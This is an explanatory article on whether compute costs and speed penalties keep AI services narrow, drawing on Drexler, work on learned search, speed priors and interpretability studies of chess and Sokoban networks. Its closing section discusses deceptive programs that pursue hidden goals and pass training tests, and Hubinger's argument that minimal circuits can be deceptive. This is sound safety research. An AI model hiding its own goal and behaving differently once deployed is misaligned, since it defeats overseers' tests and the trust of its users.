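# Do compute costs, speed pressure and regularization keep AI services lean?

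## What is the claim that cost pressure keeps AI services narrow?

An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a particular task with bounded resources, such as a translated page or a route for a delivery van. The system often has surplus capability, meaning abilities that its assigned task does not need. For example, a language model that answers questions about train times can usually also write verse and explain tax law. Surplus capability also includes unneeded things the model could do after a little further training.

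An AI service with more capability than its task needs can use extra memory, electricity and money. Surplus capability also worries people who work on AI safety, because a system with wide knowledge of the world and some skill at planning could cause harm in ways that a plain translator could not. Some researchers expect cost pressure to remove this danger by limiting each service to what its task needs. Cost pressure means any force in training, selection or deployment that penalizes size, running time, energy use or spending. K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) sets out this argument at length.

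### What it costs to train and run a model

Most AI systems today are neural networks, which are very long calculations with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A large language model has billions of them, and they start out random. Developers then show the network examples and compute a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the output they wanted. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. An algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to the next batch of examples. After many rounds, the network performs well on examples like those it was trained on. Developers don't write its skills by hand or get a list of them when training ends.

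Developers pay to train a model once, but they pay to run it (inference) every time somebody uses it. The cost per use rises with the number of parameters the calculation uses. If training costs T and each of N uses costs c, the total is T + N × c, so which part is larger depends on how much the service is used. If shrinking a model costs a million dollars and saves a tenth of a cent per query, the work pays for itself after a billion queries. A search engine would reach that number much sooner than a museum's chatbot.

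Three techniques for making networks smaller or simpler come up often in this debate, and Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried all three in *On the creation of narrow AI*. Regularization adds a term to the training objective that penalizes some property of the model, usually the size of its weights. Pruning deletes weights, neurons or larger parts from a trained network, and developers often train the network further to repair the damage. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Fine-tuning, which is more common than any of these, trains an existing model a little more on material from one task and doesn't necessarily make it smaller.

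### Drexler's argument

Drexler, an engineer known for early work on molecular nanotechnology, wrote the 2019 report at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the literature at the time described advanced AI as a single agent pursuing goals. The report instead describes many services, including some that develop new services, which together cover whatever people want done. If very powerful processes are optimizing these services, why would each of them stay limited?

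Drexler argues that harder optimization can make an AI system less capable, and therefore less dangerous, when its task is bounded and its use of resources is penalized. Writers on AI risk had often assumed the opposite, he says, because they had open-ended goals and loose budgets in mind. He compares AI systems to vehicles. A competitive race car cannot carry a load of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record, because each design uses its weight and space for something else. Similarly, Drexler holds, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, and an efficient path planner will never translate. He reasons that "because off-task capabilities are costly, they will be excluded by cost-sensitive optimization."

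Drexler makes the argument in words, but it can also be written algebraically. Let P be a system's performance on its task, R the resources it uses, and λ (lambda) the weight that the builder puts on resources. The builder looks for the system with the highest P − λR. An extra capability that raises performance by ΔP and resource use by ΔR is worth including only if ΔP is greater than λΔR. A surplus capability adds nothing to performance on the task, so its ΔP is zero, and the builder leaves it out whenever λΔR is positive.

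The weight λ need not match the real price of computation. Drexler points out that developers can choose it to shape the system they are building, so a cautious developer could set it much higher than the electricity price would imply. But a developer who keeps raising the weight to remove what the task doesn't need will eventually remove things it uses as well. Suppose some background knowledge raises a translator's score by 2 points and its computing needs by 10 percent. At a weight of 0.1 points per percent, the penalty is 1 point, so the translator keeps the knowledge. At 0.3, the penalty is 3 points, so the translator loses the knowledge and its translations get worse.

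The safety benefit comes from limiting planning. A common fear is that a powerful system with a badly specified goal will find a perverse plan, one that satisfies the letter of the goal in a way its makers never considered. Drexler observes that making such plans takes information and computation. A system under pressure to minimize off-task modelling and planning has less of both available for this. The literature calls the mechanism involved learned search, a procedure inside a trained model that compares options against a goal. Drexler writes that the optimized components in an AI development system will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination."

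A related mechanism supplies a capability from outside the system. If a system has access to an efficient external tool throughout training, then under suitable optimization pressure it will not develop its own equivalent. A model with a fast and reliable calculator, for example, gains little by devoting parameters to long division. Developers can also monitor when the system uses the capability, since each use goes through an identifiable tool. The mechanism requires that the tool uses fewer resources than an internal version would, and that training favors that saving.

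Drexler states the claim in stronger and weaker forms. In the strong form, competencies far from a system's focus, such as theorem proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent." Elsewhere in the same chapter, Drexler allows that a service might perform tasks nobody knows about, as long as those tasks are not both costly and irrelevant to what its users want. This weaker form is easier to defend, but under it a service could keep an off-task capability that costs almost nothing, and that capability could still be harmful.

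Drexler also makes the whole argument conditional on objectives that are bounded in space, time and scope, and on a measure of success that penalizes both resource use and unintended effects. He considers these conditions natural for services. Boundedness is important because if a system's task is to earn as much money as possible for as long as possible, nearly every capability becomes useful, and there is hardly any surplus left to exclude. Drexler keeps this condition in his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he argues that for bounded tasks, optimizing means using fewer resources.

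According to *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex essay about the report, Drexler still assumes somebody will eventually build a general agent, and hopes that a strong ecosystem of AI services will help contain it. That hope is one reason to care whether the services are as limited as the argument implies.

### The 2015 proposal to shrink a learner

An earlier text works from a similar intuition and reaches a rather different kind of system. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, imagined a time when AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody can read what is inside them, and no full solution to the problem of controlling them exists. MDL stands for minimum description length, and the description length of a program or model is the number of bits needed to write it down. (The "distillation" in the title is a metaphor for concentrating something. It does not refer to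 a student imitating a teacher.)

The proposal is for developers to ask an AI system to make another system smaller rather than smarter, on condition that the smaller system can still pass a broad range of tests after studying suitable curricula. The smaller system doesn't need to start with anything it can learn later from a curriculum.

Vocabulary is Drexler's clearest example. It takes many bits to store and is easy to teach, and a Chinese dictionary cannot be derived from first principles. Infants show that a general learner can begin without any vocabulary. For the same reason, a small learner would leave out most of biology and history, and the parts of chemistry that depend on physical constants such as the mass of the electron. The knowledge it would have to keep, perhaps only implicitly, falls within mathematics, logic, statistics and similar fields.

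Cost pressure would also remove specific plans for acting on the outside world, because they must contain facts about that world, which take up bits and aren't needed for general learning. Drexler considers the objection that a hostile system might embed a plan in structures the learner does need, so that nobody could find it and remove it. He replies that a sufficiently capable process could build new, compact structures that perform the same functions, and discard the old ones without ever understanding them. That seems right for a process that rebuilds from nothing, but it is much less reassuring for one that trims an existing network.

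The 2015 proposal removes knowledge but keeps general learning ability, whereas the 2019 argument is about removing abilities unrelated to the task. Short and narrow are therefore separate properties, though they are easy to confuse. A compact general learner has a short description but could learn to do almost anything, so pressure on description length alone may favour generality.

Drexler did connect the two ideas. Developers would turn copies of the small learner into specialists by giving each a metered, audited course of study in one field. They would then shrink each copy a second time, scoring it on resource use and performance in its field. This would limit the room for other functions and could even remove the ability to learn. The second round of shrinking is an early version of the 2019 argument. Drexler conceded in 2015 that it would sometimes be hard to judge how much specialization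 such methods could produce.

### One general technology, many services

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after the 2019 report came out. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler (2023) judged that the report's abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very unlike anything Drexler had expected. The main concession was that a single general technology can support many different services, whereas Drexler had envisioned specialized systems behind specialized services. Drexler thinks this helps specialization, since developers can adapt a general model to a role with fine-tuning or written instructions.

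Drexler still held that cost pressure pushes language models to become smaller and more efficient, all else equal. But he acknowledged in the same passage that all else is often not equal, because more capable models attract more demand, which means more running copies and greater total resource use. Models can therefore become more efficient per query even as capability, demand and total resource use grow.

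The meaning of "specialized" has changed. The 2019 translator is lean, since it cannot plan a vehicle's path. A translation service of the kind Drexler describes in 2023 is also task-focused in use, but it is not lean. It may be a general model instructed to translate, and it might plan the path well if asked.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the same period, explains the economics behind the change (CAIS, or comprehensive AI services, is Drexler's overall model). The post interprets the 2019 report as suggesting that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, with as little computation as the task allowed, and calls this extremely wasteful once training becomes expensive. In its invented example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs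 another $1 billion. The two routes cost the same for one task, but for ten tasks separate training costs $10 trillion and the shared model costs $1.009 trillion. Drexler had listed the cost of training among the pressures towards leanness, but in this example it pushes developers to build a general model first.

Running costs, by contrast, push companies towards narrower models. The post argues that general models are more expensive to run than specialized ones, so after fine-tuning a company will want to compress the model as far as it can while keeping acceptable performance on the task. A model doing the work of a chief executive might benefit from being extremely general, while a translation model can probably manage with much less breadth. Similar predictions are still being made. Edwards (2025), in *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper*, reported that people in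 the industry expect a shift towards small models for specific tasks.

The cost argument can still apply to general models, but it has to explain how surplus capability is removed. In the simplest reading of the 2019 version, surplus capability never appears, because training doesn't reward it. A general model has that surplus from the start. Drexler allowed for this in 2019, remarking that extracting skills from a trained system can be easier than learning them afresh. Starting from a general model is also the usual practice today. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent systems in any given domain are general ones, and that developers typically make single-domain models by fine-tuning a general model.

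### Four premises

Laid out step by step, the argument needs four things to be true at once.

1. Surplus capability costs something. The seats missing from a race car would have had weight. It is less clear what a translator saves by being unable to write a limerick, because the knowledge of words, rhythm and idiom that goes into a limerick also goes into a good translation. If an unneeded skill mostly reuses machinery that the task needs anyway, its extra cost could be close to zero.

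2. The process that builds the system charges for that cost. Training responds only to what is in the training objective. A company may pay dearly for electricity, but unless some term in the objective stands for running time or size, the electricity bill has no effect on the parameters. The company can still compare finished models and buy the cheapest one that works. That is cost pressure as well, though of a blunter sort, since it picks out whole models and leaves the skills inside them alone.

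3. The process can remove the surplus without harming the task. A leaner system that does the job equally well may exist, and the builder may still have no way to get to it. Engineers can leave the seats out of a car because seats are separate objects. A network's skills may be spread across the same parameters, so that cutting one damages another.

4. The task does not itself call for general machinery. Consider a translator faced with the sentence "The van would not fit in the garage because it was too tall." French has to choose a gender for "it", and choosing correctly means knowing that the van is the tall thing. With "too low" in place of "too tall", the answer flips to the garage. Drexler's own report maintains that extensive world knowledge can improve translation, and that a tight focus on a task does not require tight limits on knowledge. The translator that will never plan a vehicle's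 path may therefore need to know quite a lot about vehicles.

In the earlier notation, the cost premise is that ΔR > 0, and the charging premise is that λ > 0. The premise about the task is that ΔP is zero, or at least too small to justify including the capability. The removal premise has no symbol because the formula assumes that the builder can find the best system. Drexler claims that even approximate optimization constrains a system strongly. This may well be true of the system's large features, but it is much less obvious for a small skill that uses few resources and is hard to separate from useful ones.

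The reason a service ends up broad also depends on which premise fails. If surplus capabilities add no cost, if nothing penalizes them, or if they can't be removed, the service carries capabilities its task does not need. If the task requires general capabilities, they aren't surplus, and even a perfectly efficient service would be broad.

### Suppressed and removed capabilities

Testing any of this requires a way to tell whether a capability has been removed or only suppressed. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general model into a translation service, and the service never plans a route. The ability to plan routes may have disappeared from the parameters, or it may remain there unused. The service would behave the same way in both cases, so researchers use a relearning test. They train the model briefly on route planning and check whether it learns faster than a model that never had the skill.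 If it does, the capability was suppressed rather than removed.

An experiment by Michaud and colleagues shows both outcomes on a small scale. They trained small networks on an artificial task: to determine whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits is odd or even. Some bits act as switches that select the positions, so each setting of the switches is a separate skill. The researchers then pruned neurons to try to keep one composite skill and remove another. They pruned as much as they could while the wanted skill remained recoverable, but a little extra training often brought back part of the unwanted skill too. That training was too short to learn such a skill from scratch, so part of the original mechanism must have survived the pruning. Results varied considerably between random starting points, and in some networks the unwanted skill was permanently lost.

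The outcome changed when the researchers added a round of regularization before pruning. They trained the network further on the wanted skill alone, with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. After that, they could not bring the unwanted skill back at any level of pruning. These are tiny networks on an invented task, so they are weak evidence of how often either outcome occurs in large language models. But they do show that two networks that both fail at a skill can differ in how easily they regain it.

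Whether a capability is absent or only suppressed matters for both cost and safety. Parameters that hold a suppressed capability still take up memory and may add to the running cost, so a service with many suppressed skills is narrow in behaviour but not lean. Anyone who can train the model further may also be able to restore those skills. Drexler's claim is about what a system is able to do, so a company that only instructs its model to refuse off-topic requests provides no evidence for or against it.

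The relearning test also has a weakness, because "quickly" is a matter of degree and a broadly trained model may learn a new skill fast if its general features suit that skill. A fair comparison therefore needs a second model with a similar background that lacks only the skill in question, and one rarely exists for a large commercial model.

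## Does a limit on size or running time discourage internal search?

Drexler's argument combines all of a system's resources into one quantity, R. But a program's size and its running time are separate resources, and reducing one often increases the other. For example, a post office can print the price of every possible parcel in a thick book, where a clerk can look up any price in seconds. Or it can print a one-line pricing formula, which takes up much less space but takes the clerk longer to use because it requires some arithmetic.

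Whether a limit applies to size or running time matters for safety because learned search tends to make a program shorter and slower. A penalty on size could therefore encourage search, while a penalty on running time could discourage it.

### Two ways through a maze

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training produces a model that does its own searching. To qualify, a model must search using an explicitly represented objective; good results aren't enough. A bottle cap holds water in very reliably because a person searched for a good design, but the cap itself runs no search. Image classifiers are generally similar, because training searches for parameters that classify well and the finished network just applies them.

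The training algorithm can search for good behaviour in advance and leave the model with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that need no further search. Alternatively, it can produce a model that does some of the searching each time it runs.

The paper's maze example shows why a size penalty favours a model that searches. Suppose a program has to output a route through one long, complicated maze. It could store the route as a list of turns. At two bits per turn (enough for left, right or straight on), a route of 1,000 turns takes 2,000 bits. Or it could contain a general method for finding paths, such as trying each branch and backing out of dead ends, which takes about the same number of bits however long the maze is. If training selects for a short program, it may therefore produce the path-finder, which can solve every maze even though training used only one.

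In the terms of Drexler's argument, the ability to solve other mazes is a surplus capability, but leaving it out would make the program longer, so a penalty on size would favor keeping it.

A penalty on running time, by contrast, discourages internal search. Exploring dead ends takes many more steps than reading out a stored list, so a program does better under this penalty if training has worked out the answers beforehand. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that penalizing description length favours learned search and penalizing running time disfavours it. It remains open whether ordinary training imposes either penalty, and whether a very fast program could still contain a goal of its own.

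Shrinking a network is the most obvious way to save memory, but the hypothesis gives reason to doubt that it prevents planning. A network with few parameters cannot store many special cases, so training has to rely on compact, reusable methods. However, a very small network may have no room for a search procedure, and the same paper lists large capacity among the things that make learned search more likely. The theory doesn't specify the size at which one effect outweighs the other.

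Training also may not find the shortest program, because it proceeds by small changes that each improve performance, and a search procedure may be useless until most of its parts are in place. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability.

Giving a model memory makes search easier, because it can store intermediate results and continue a long calculation the next time it runs. If developers build a search program into the system by hand, learned search becomes less useful, because the model only has to supply the objective or the heuristics. Drexler's external tools would have a similar effect.

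### How much variety the task contains

Search helps more on some tasks than others. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce a search procedure for it. Chess has far too many positions for simple rules to be enough. Hubinger and colleagues propose that search helps in varied environments because a searching model only has to find a good action for its current situation, whereas a stored heuristic has to work in every situation the model might meet.

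They therefore suggest, citing Drexler, that developers might make learned search less likely by keeping each system's training task highly restricted. A collection of such services might still compete with a general system.

A small mathematical model in the paper makes the reasoning explicit. Training chooses the amount of search x* given by

x* = argmax (P − f(x))/N + x

where "argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression largest. N is the number of different situations in the environment, and the model assumes that each one needs a completely different policy. P is the total optimization power that the training algorithm applies, roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate policies. The finished model does x bits of searching in each situation it meets, and f(x) is what training has to spend to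 build a model capable of that. The remainder, P − f(x), goes into tuning heuristics. It cannot be negative, and it has to be shared among all N situations. Search at run time doesn't have to be shared, because the model can apply all of it to the situation at hand.

With the invented values P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best amount of search is x = N/2, up to a maximum of 10, where building the search uses up the whole training budget.

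| Situations (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Total bits per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

With two situations, search improves the total by 1 percent. With twenty it doubles the total, and training spends nothing on heuristics.

The paper's model has no penalty for run-time search. Cost pressure can be added to it as a penalty c for each bit of search. The quantity to maximize becomes (100 − x²)/N + x − cx, and the best amount of search is x = N(1 − c)/2, as long as the training budget doesn't limit it. With ten situations, a penalty of 0.5 reduces the best amount of search from 5 bits to 2.5, and a penalty of 1 or more reduces it to zero.

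But a more varied environment can offset the penalty on running time. At a penalty of c = 0.5, an environment with 40 situations returns search to 10 bits. With 100 situations, search stays at its maximum of 10 bits until c exceeds 0.8. A moderate penalty on running time therefore reduces search in uniform tasks but may not reduce it in varied ones.

Setting f(x) = x² favours search, because the first small amount takes almost no bits to build. Suppose instead that any search requires a fixed 20 bits on top of x², as it might if the procedure is useless until most of it exists. With two situations, building a one-bit search would lower the total from 50 to 40.5, so training would build none. With ten situations, a five-bit search would still raise the total from 10 to 10.5. This fixed requirement is another addition to the paper's model, and it favours Drexler, since sufficiently uniform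 services would contain no learned search even with no penalty on running time.

The assumption that every situation needs its own policy is strong. Sentences in the same language share a grammar and most of a vocabulary, so one translation heuristic can work for thousands of them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is somewhat vague because it depends on how finely one divides the environment.

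However, N measures variety within a task, not the task's breadth. A service that only plans delivery routes is highly specialized in Drexler's sense, but it faces a new set of addresses every morning. Restricting a service to one job will not make learned search unlikely if the details of that job keep changing.

### Length and time in one measure

Computer scientists had ways of combining size and running time long before this debate. Leonid Levin's measure charges a program p that produces an output x

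Kt-cost(p, x) = |p| + log t(p, x)

where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. The logarithm is to base 2, so doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of length. The Levin complexity of x, written Kt(x), is the lowest such cost among all programs that produce x.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published under that name in 2002, uses a related idea to assign probabilities. The construction already appears in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, an earlier paper of Schmidhuber's from 2000. It begins with a procedure called FAST, which runs every possible program in phases. In phase i, each program of length |p| up to i runs for 2^(i − |p|) steps, so short programs get more time than long ones. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and the prior gives it half the weight:

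S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) S_i(x), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here S_i(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over the programs whose output in phase i begins with x. The formula is based on the principle that the total probability of everything that takes longer than time t to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, rewrote this in a form that is easier to interpret. Up to a constant factor, each program that produces x contributes 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x). An extra bit of length therefore divides a program's weight by four, while doubling its running time only halves it. They also proposed a variant in which a program contributes 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x), which is 2 raised to minus its Levin cost.

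The penalty for running time is weak. Suppose a service has to give the first turn for any of 5,000 known mazes, and running time is measured per answer. A table with two bits per maze takes 10,000 bits, and looking up an entry takes 2^10 steps, or about a thousand. A 300-bit search program works out each answer afresh in 2^40 steps, or about a trillion. The table's Levin cost is 10,000 + 10 = 10,010, and the search program's is 300 + 40 = 340. The gap is wider in Schmidhuber's prior, which gives the table a weight of about 2^(−20,010) and the search program about 2^(−640). The search program would have to run for more than 2^9,710 steps before its Levin cost exceeded the table's.

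A penalty proportional to running time reverses the order and favors the table over the search program. If each step adds as much to the penalty as one bit, the total is 11,024 for the table and more than a trillion for the search program. Even a penalty of one bit per 100 million steps is enough to give the table the lower total.

Electricity bills are much closer to this proportional charge than to Levin's logarithm. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the table answers in about a microsecond and the search takes 18 minutes. The speed prior is therefore a poor model of commercial cost pressure. Schmidhuber proved that programs much slower than the fastest ones lose all their influence as the output grows without limit, but with a fixed task and a finite program, length can easily outweigh speed. A developer also couldn't train with the speed prior directly, because Filan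 and colleagues proved that neither version of the prior can be computed in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Game-playing networks can help test the theory because many of them have one narrow task and a fixed amount of computation per move. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search program and studied the network alone. The network passes each position through its 15 layers once and outputs a probability for every legal move, so it cannot spend longer on a hard position. It has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. Even so, its rating on the chess website Lichess is over 2600.

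The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move. They discarded the ones that a weaker Leela network could solve, since rules of thumb might be enough for those, and kept the roughly 22,500 remaining puzzles that Leela solved. They then looked inside the stronger network for information about the third move of the winning line, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

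In one experiment, researchers made a small change to a position, such as adding a piece, that greatly altered Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its internal values for one square with those from the changed position. If the answer got worse, that square had held information the network needed. Replacing the values for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding this one, the changed square and the square where the first move lands.

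Components called attention heads move information between squares. One head often carried information from the landing square of the third move back to the landing square of the first. When the researchers set that connection, one of about 1.5 million, to zero, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was large enough to lower a move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent or lower. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. When the researchers stopped the relevant heads from carrying information away from the third move's landing square, the effect was at least that large in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested.

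They also trained a probe, a simple model used to read information from a network's internal values. The probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe was reading the square from the trained network rather than computing it.

This is good evidence of look-ahead under a tight time limit, although chess strongly favours it. Leela was trained on games that an earlier version of the engine played using explicit search, and it was rewarded for matching the results of that search. Few commercial tasks would train a model so directly to imitate a search program.

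Looking ahead along one line is also not enough to count as learned search, which involves comparing options. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that Leela processes more than one sequence of moves and sometimes looks up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot with the position.

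Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network. They broke its calculations into features, small components that often have a recognizable meaning, such as "squares this bishop can reach". In each position, they listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the two most probable moves. The two lists overlapped by only 7 percent on average. In positions where one move was clearly ahead, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1 percent on average, but features for the rival move by only 1.8 percent.

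The network therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves in parallel, with little interaction between them until the end. Some of this separation follows from its design, since the output layer scores each move using its starting and ending squares. The process is also quite unlike a careful search. A program that checked every possible move one step ahead would always find an immediate checkmate, but in one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the network gives White's mating move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent.

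*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) offers an explanation for some of these mistakes. The researchers used the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer already favoured the right move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were all present, but most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network away from that preference, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. They did not run a relearning test, but the result resembles a suppressed capability.

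### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Several research teams have studied a type of network that learns the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of how the boxes move. The usual version applies its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory from one move to the next.

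Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together these formed a map of future moves, which became more accurate when the researchers gave the agent extra time before its first move. The agent extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

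To check that the agent used this map, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the agent's internal values to mark the short route as one it would never take and to point the first step towards the long one. When they edited the values for the agent's own route, it solved the level the long way in 90.1 to 98.8 percent of cases, depending on the layer they edited. When they edited the values for a box's route, the figure was 56.2 to 80.6 percent. Random edits of similar strength succeeded at most about a third of the time on average.

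Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar study on harder levels. Their network has only 1.29 million parameters, but a probe could predict at least 90 percent of its box moves 50 steps in advance. Editing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's move accordingly in 49.3 percent of cases. The success rate was 82.5 percent when they tried every alternative direction and counted a success if any worked.

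This study also comes closest to testing a penalty on running time. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step and gains 10 for finishing a level. It still often walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first few moves, and its plan improves faster while it circles than at other times. Circling for six steps loses 0.6 points, so, counting only the finishing bonus, it raises the agent's expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than six percentage points.

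The researchers confirmed the explanation with two tests. When they made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75 percent of the early circling disappeared. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more waiting replaced circling, while the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant. So the agents had learned to get extra computation and use it, despite a penalty on every step.

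Planning also did not depend on repeating the calculation before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar results in a version with one layer applied once, and Bush and colleagues also reported planning in agents without the repetition. This is partly because an agent that remembers its plan from one move to the next can build it up gradually, so a cap on computation per move only weakly limits its planning.

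It is less clear whether the agent searches, in the sense of comparing complete plans. The 2024 study looked for an internal score attached to each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search explicitly. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained much of the mechanism. The network stores its plan in 59 of its internal grids, called path channels. Erasing what these had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 grids. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the gap.

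The network's parameters extend each path one square at a time. An obstacle produces negative values that travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route form. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The team found the same kinds of component in four other separately trained networks. Because partial plans compete, the process is at least close to learned search, even if no part of the network scores whole plans.

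### Planning without general knowledge

The fourth premise of Drexler's argument was that a bounded task does not by itself require general machinery. Chess and Sokoban are tightly bounded tasks, but small networks with little computation per move learned to look ahead in both. Planning improves the networks' play, so it isn't surplus to the task.

What these networks learned is still specific to their games. Leela's attention heads follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks, and the Sokoban network's parameters encode the effects of pushing a box. Within its game, a network can work well beyond its training examples. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending parameters by 1.4, an agent trained on 10×10 Sokoban boards solved a 40×40 level. But Drexler noted in 2015 that a plan for acting on the outside world must contain facts about that world, and these networks have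 almost none of them. His case for narrow services is therefore stronger as a claim about knowledge than as a claim about planning.

Researchers chose both games because planning helps in them, so the results don't show how often planning arises in ordinary services. A system that reads number plates probably needs little more than good heuristics. Route planning, scheduling and warehouse control are much more like Sokoban, so models built for them will probably do some form of planning, however small they are.

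Services that deal with people raise a different difficulty. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people often pursue goals, so a model that has to predict them may learn how goal-directed reasoning works and then use it for its own tasks. A service that negotiates refunds models people in every conversation, which a Sokoban agent has no reason to do, and it also has to know a fair amount about the world its customers live in.

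## Could the fastest program for a task still hide a goal of its own?

The chess and Sokoban networks plan, but only to win their games. A more worrying program would plan towards a goal of its own, and do its assigned task well only because good results keep it in use. Such a program, which researchers call deceptive, would pass every test during training and behave differently once that served its goal. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind described a powerful system of this kind as the risk that concerned them most.

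Pressure to cut compute costs should discourage hidden goals, because the task doesn't require them and reasoning about how to serve them takes computation. If Drexler's argument holds anywhere, it should hold for the program that does the task with the least computation, since nothing more can be cut from it. Theorists have therefore asked whether even this program could be deceptive.

### Christiano's question

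In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain a "daemon", an agent that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own aims.

A Boolean circuit is a set of gates connected by wires. Each gate takes one or two bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The wires never loop back, so a circuit that repeats a step a thousand times needs a thousand copies of the gates for that step.

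Circuit size is the total number of gates, and circuit depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. A circuit that adds eight numbers needs seven adding units whether it adds them one at a time or in pairs, so its size is the same, but its depth is seven units in the first case and three in the second.

Running time differs from circuit size because a program can skip instructions. Suppose a program has one branch for training and another for use in the world. During training it spends no time on the second branch, but an equivalent circuit needs gates for both. A penalty on circuit size therefore counts the gates for the dormant capability, while a penalty on running time counts only the check that keeps it dormant.

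Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task contains no daemon. A circuit might use 10,000 gates to forecast the weather and another 500 to compute whether forecasting well serves its aims. If those 500 gates output "yes" throughout training, a designer could replace them with a fixed "yes" and get a smaller circuit with the same forecasts. The new circuit would also be safer, because it could never output "no" at that step.

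This argument is hard to turn into a proof. Nobody had a precise definition of a daemon, and its reasoning about aims need not sit in a separate block of gates. That reasoning could be so entangled with the forecasting, in the extreme case through cryptographic scrambling, that no efficient procedure could extract the useful part. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof could not rely on an efficient way to build it. Christiano also thought the question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic training strongly favours simple programs.

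### Hubinger's counterexample

Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on learned search, argued later that year in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit for a task can be deceptive. His five-step argument is that, for some tasks, the smallest circuit may contain a method for learning a solution instead of the solution itself.

1. Take a family of tasks such as "here are some labelled pictures, now label this new one". Assume that the smallest circuit with a good enough average score across the family first learns a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs, and then runs it.
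2. Assume that on at least one task in the family, the policy it learns is deceptive.
3. Merge the family into a single task. Each round begins with a random draw of one original task, and the circuit then faces that task alone, with the same scoring as before.
4. The expected score on the merged task equals the average score across the family. If a circuit scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks, it scores 0.8 on the merged one. The same circuits therefore reach the required score in both cases, and the smallest of them is the same circuit.
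5. That circuit runs a deceptive policy whenever the draw picks the bad task, so the smallest circuit for the merged task is deceptive.

Steps 3 to 5 are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the two assumptions.

Hubinger's reason for the first is that storing solutions takes more gates as the family of tasks grows. For a few tasks, the smallest circuit is probably a lookup table. But if each stored policy took 1,000 gates and a general learner took a million, the learner would be smaller for any family of more than 1,000 tasks.

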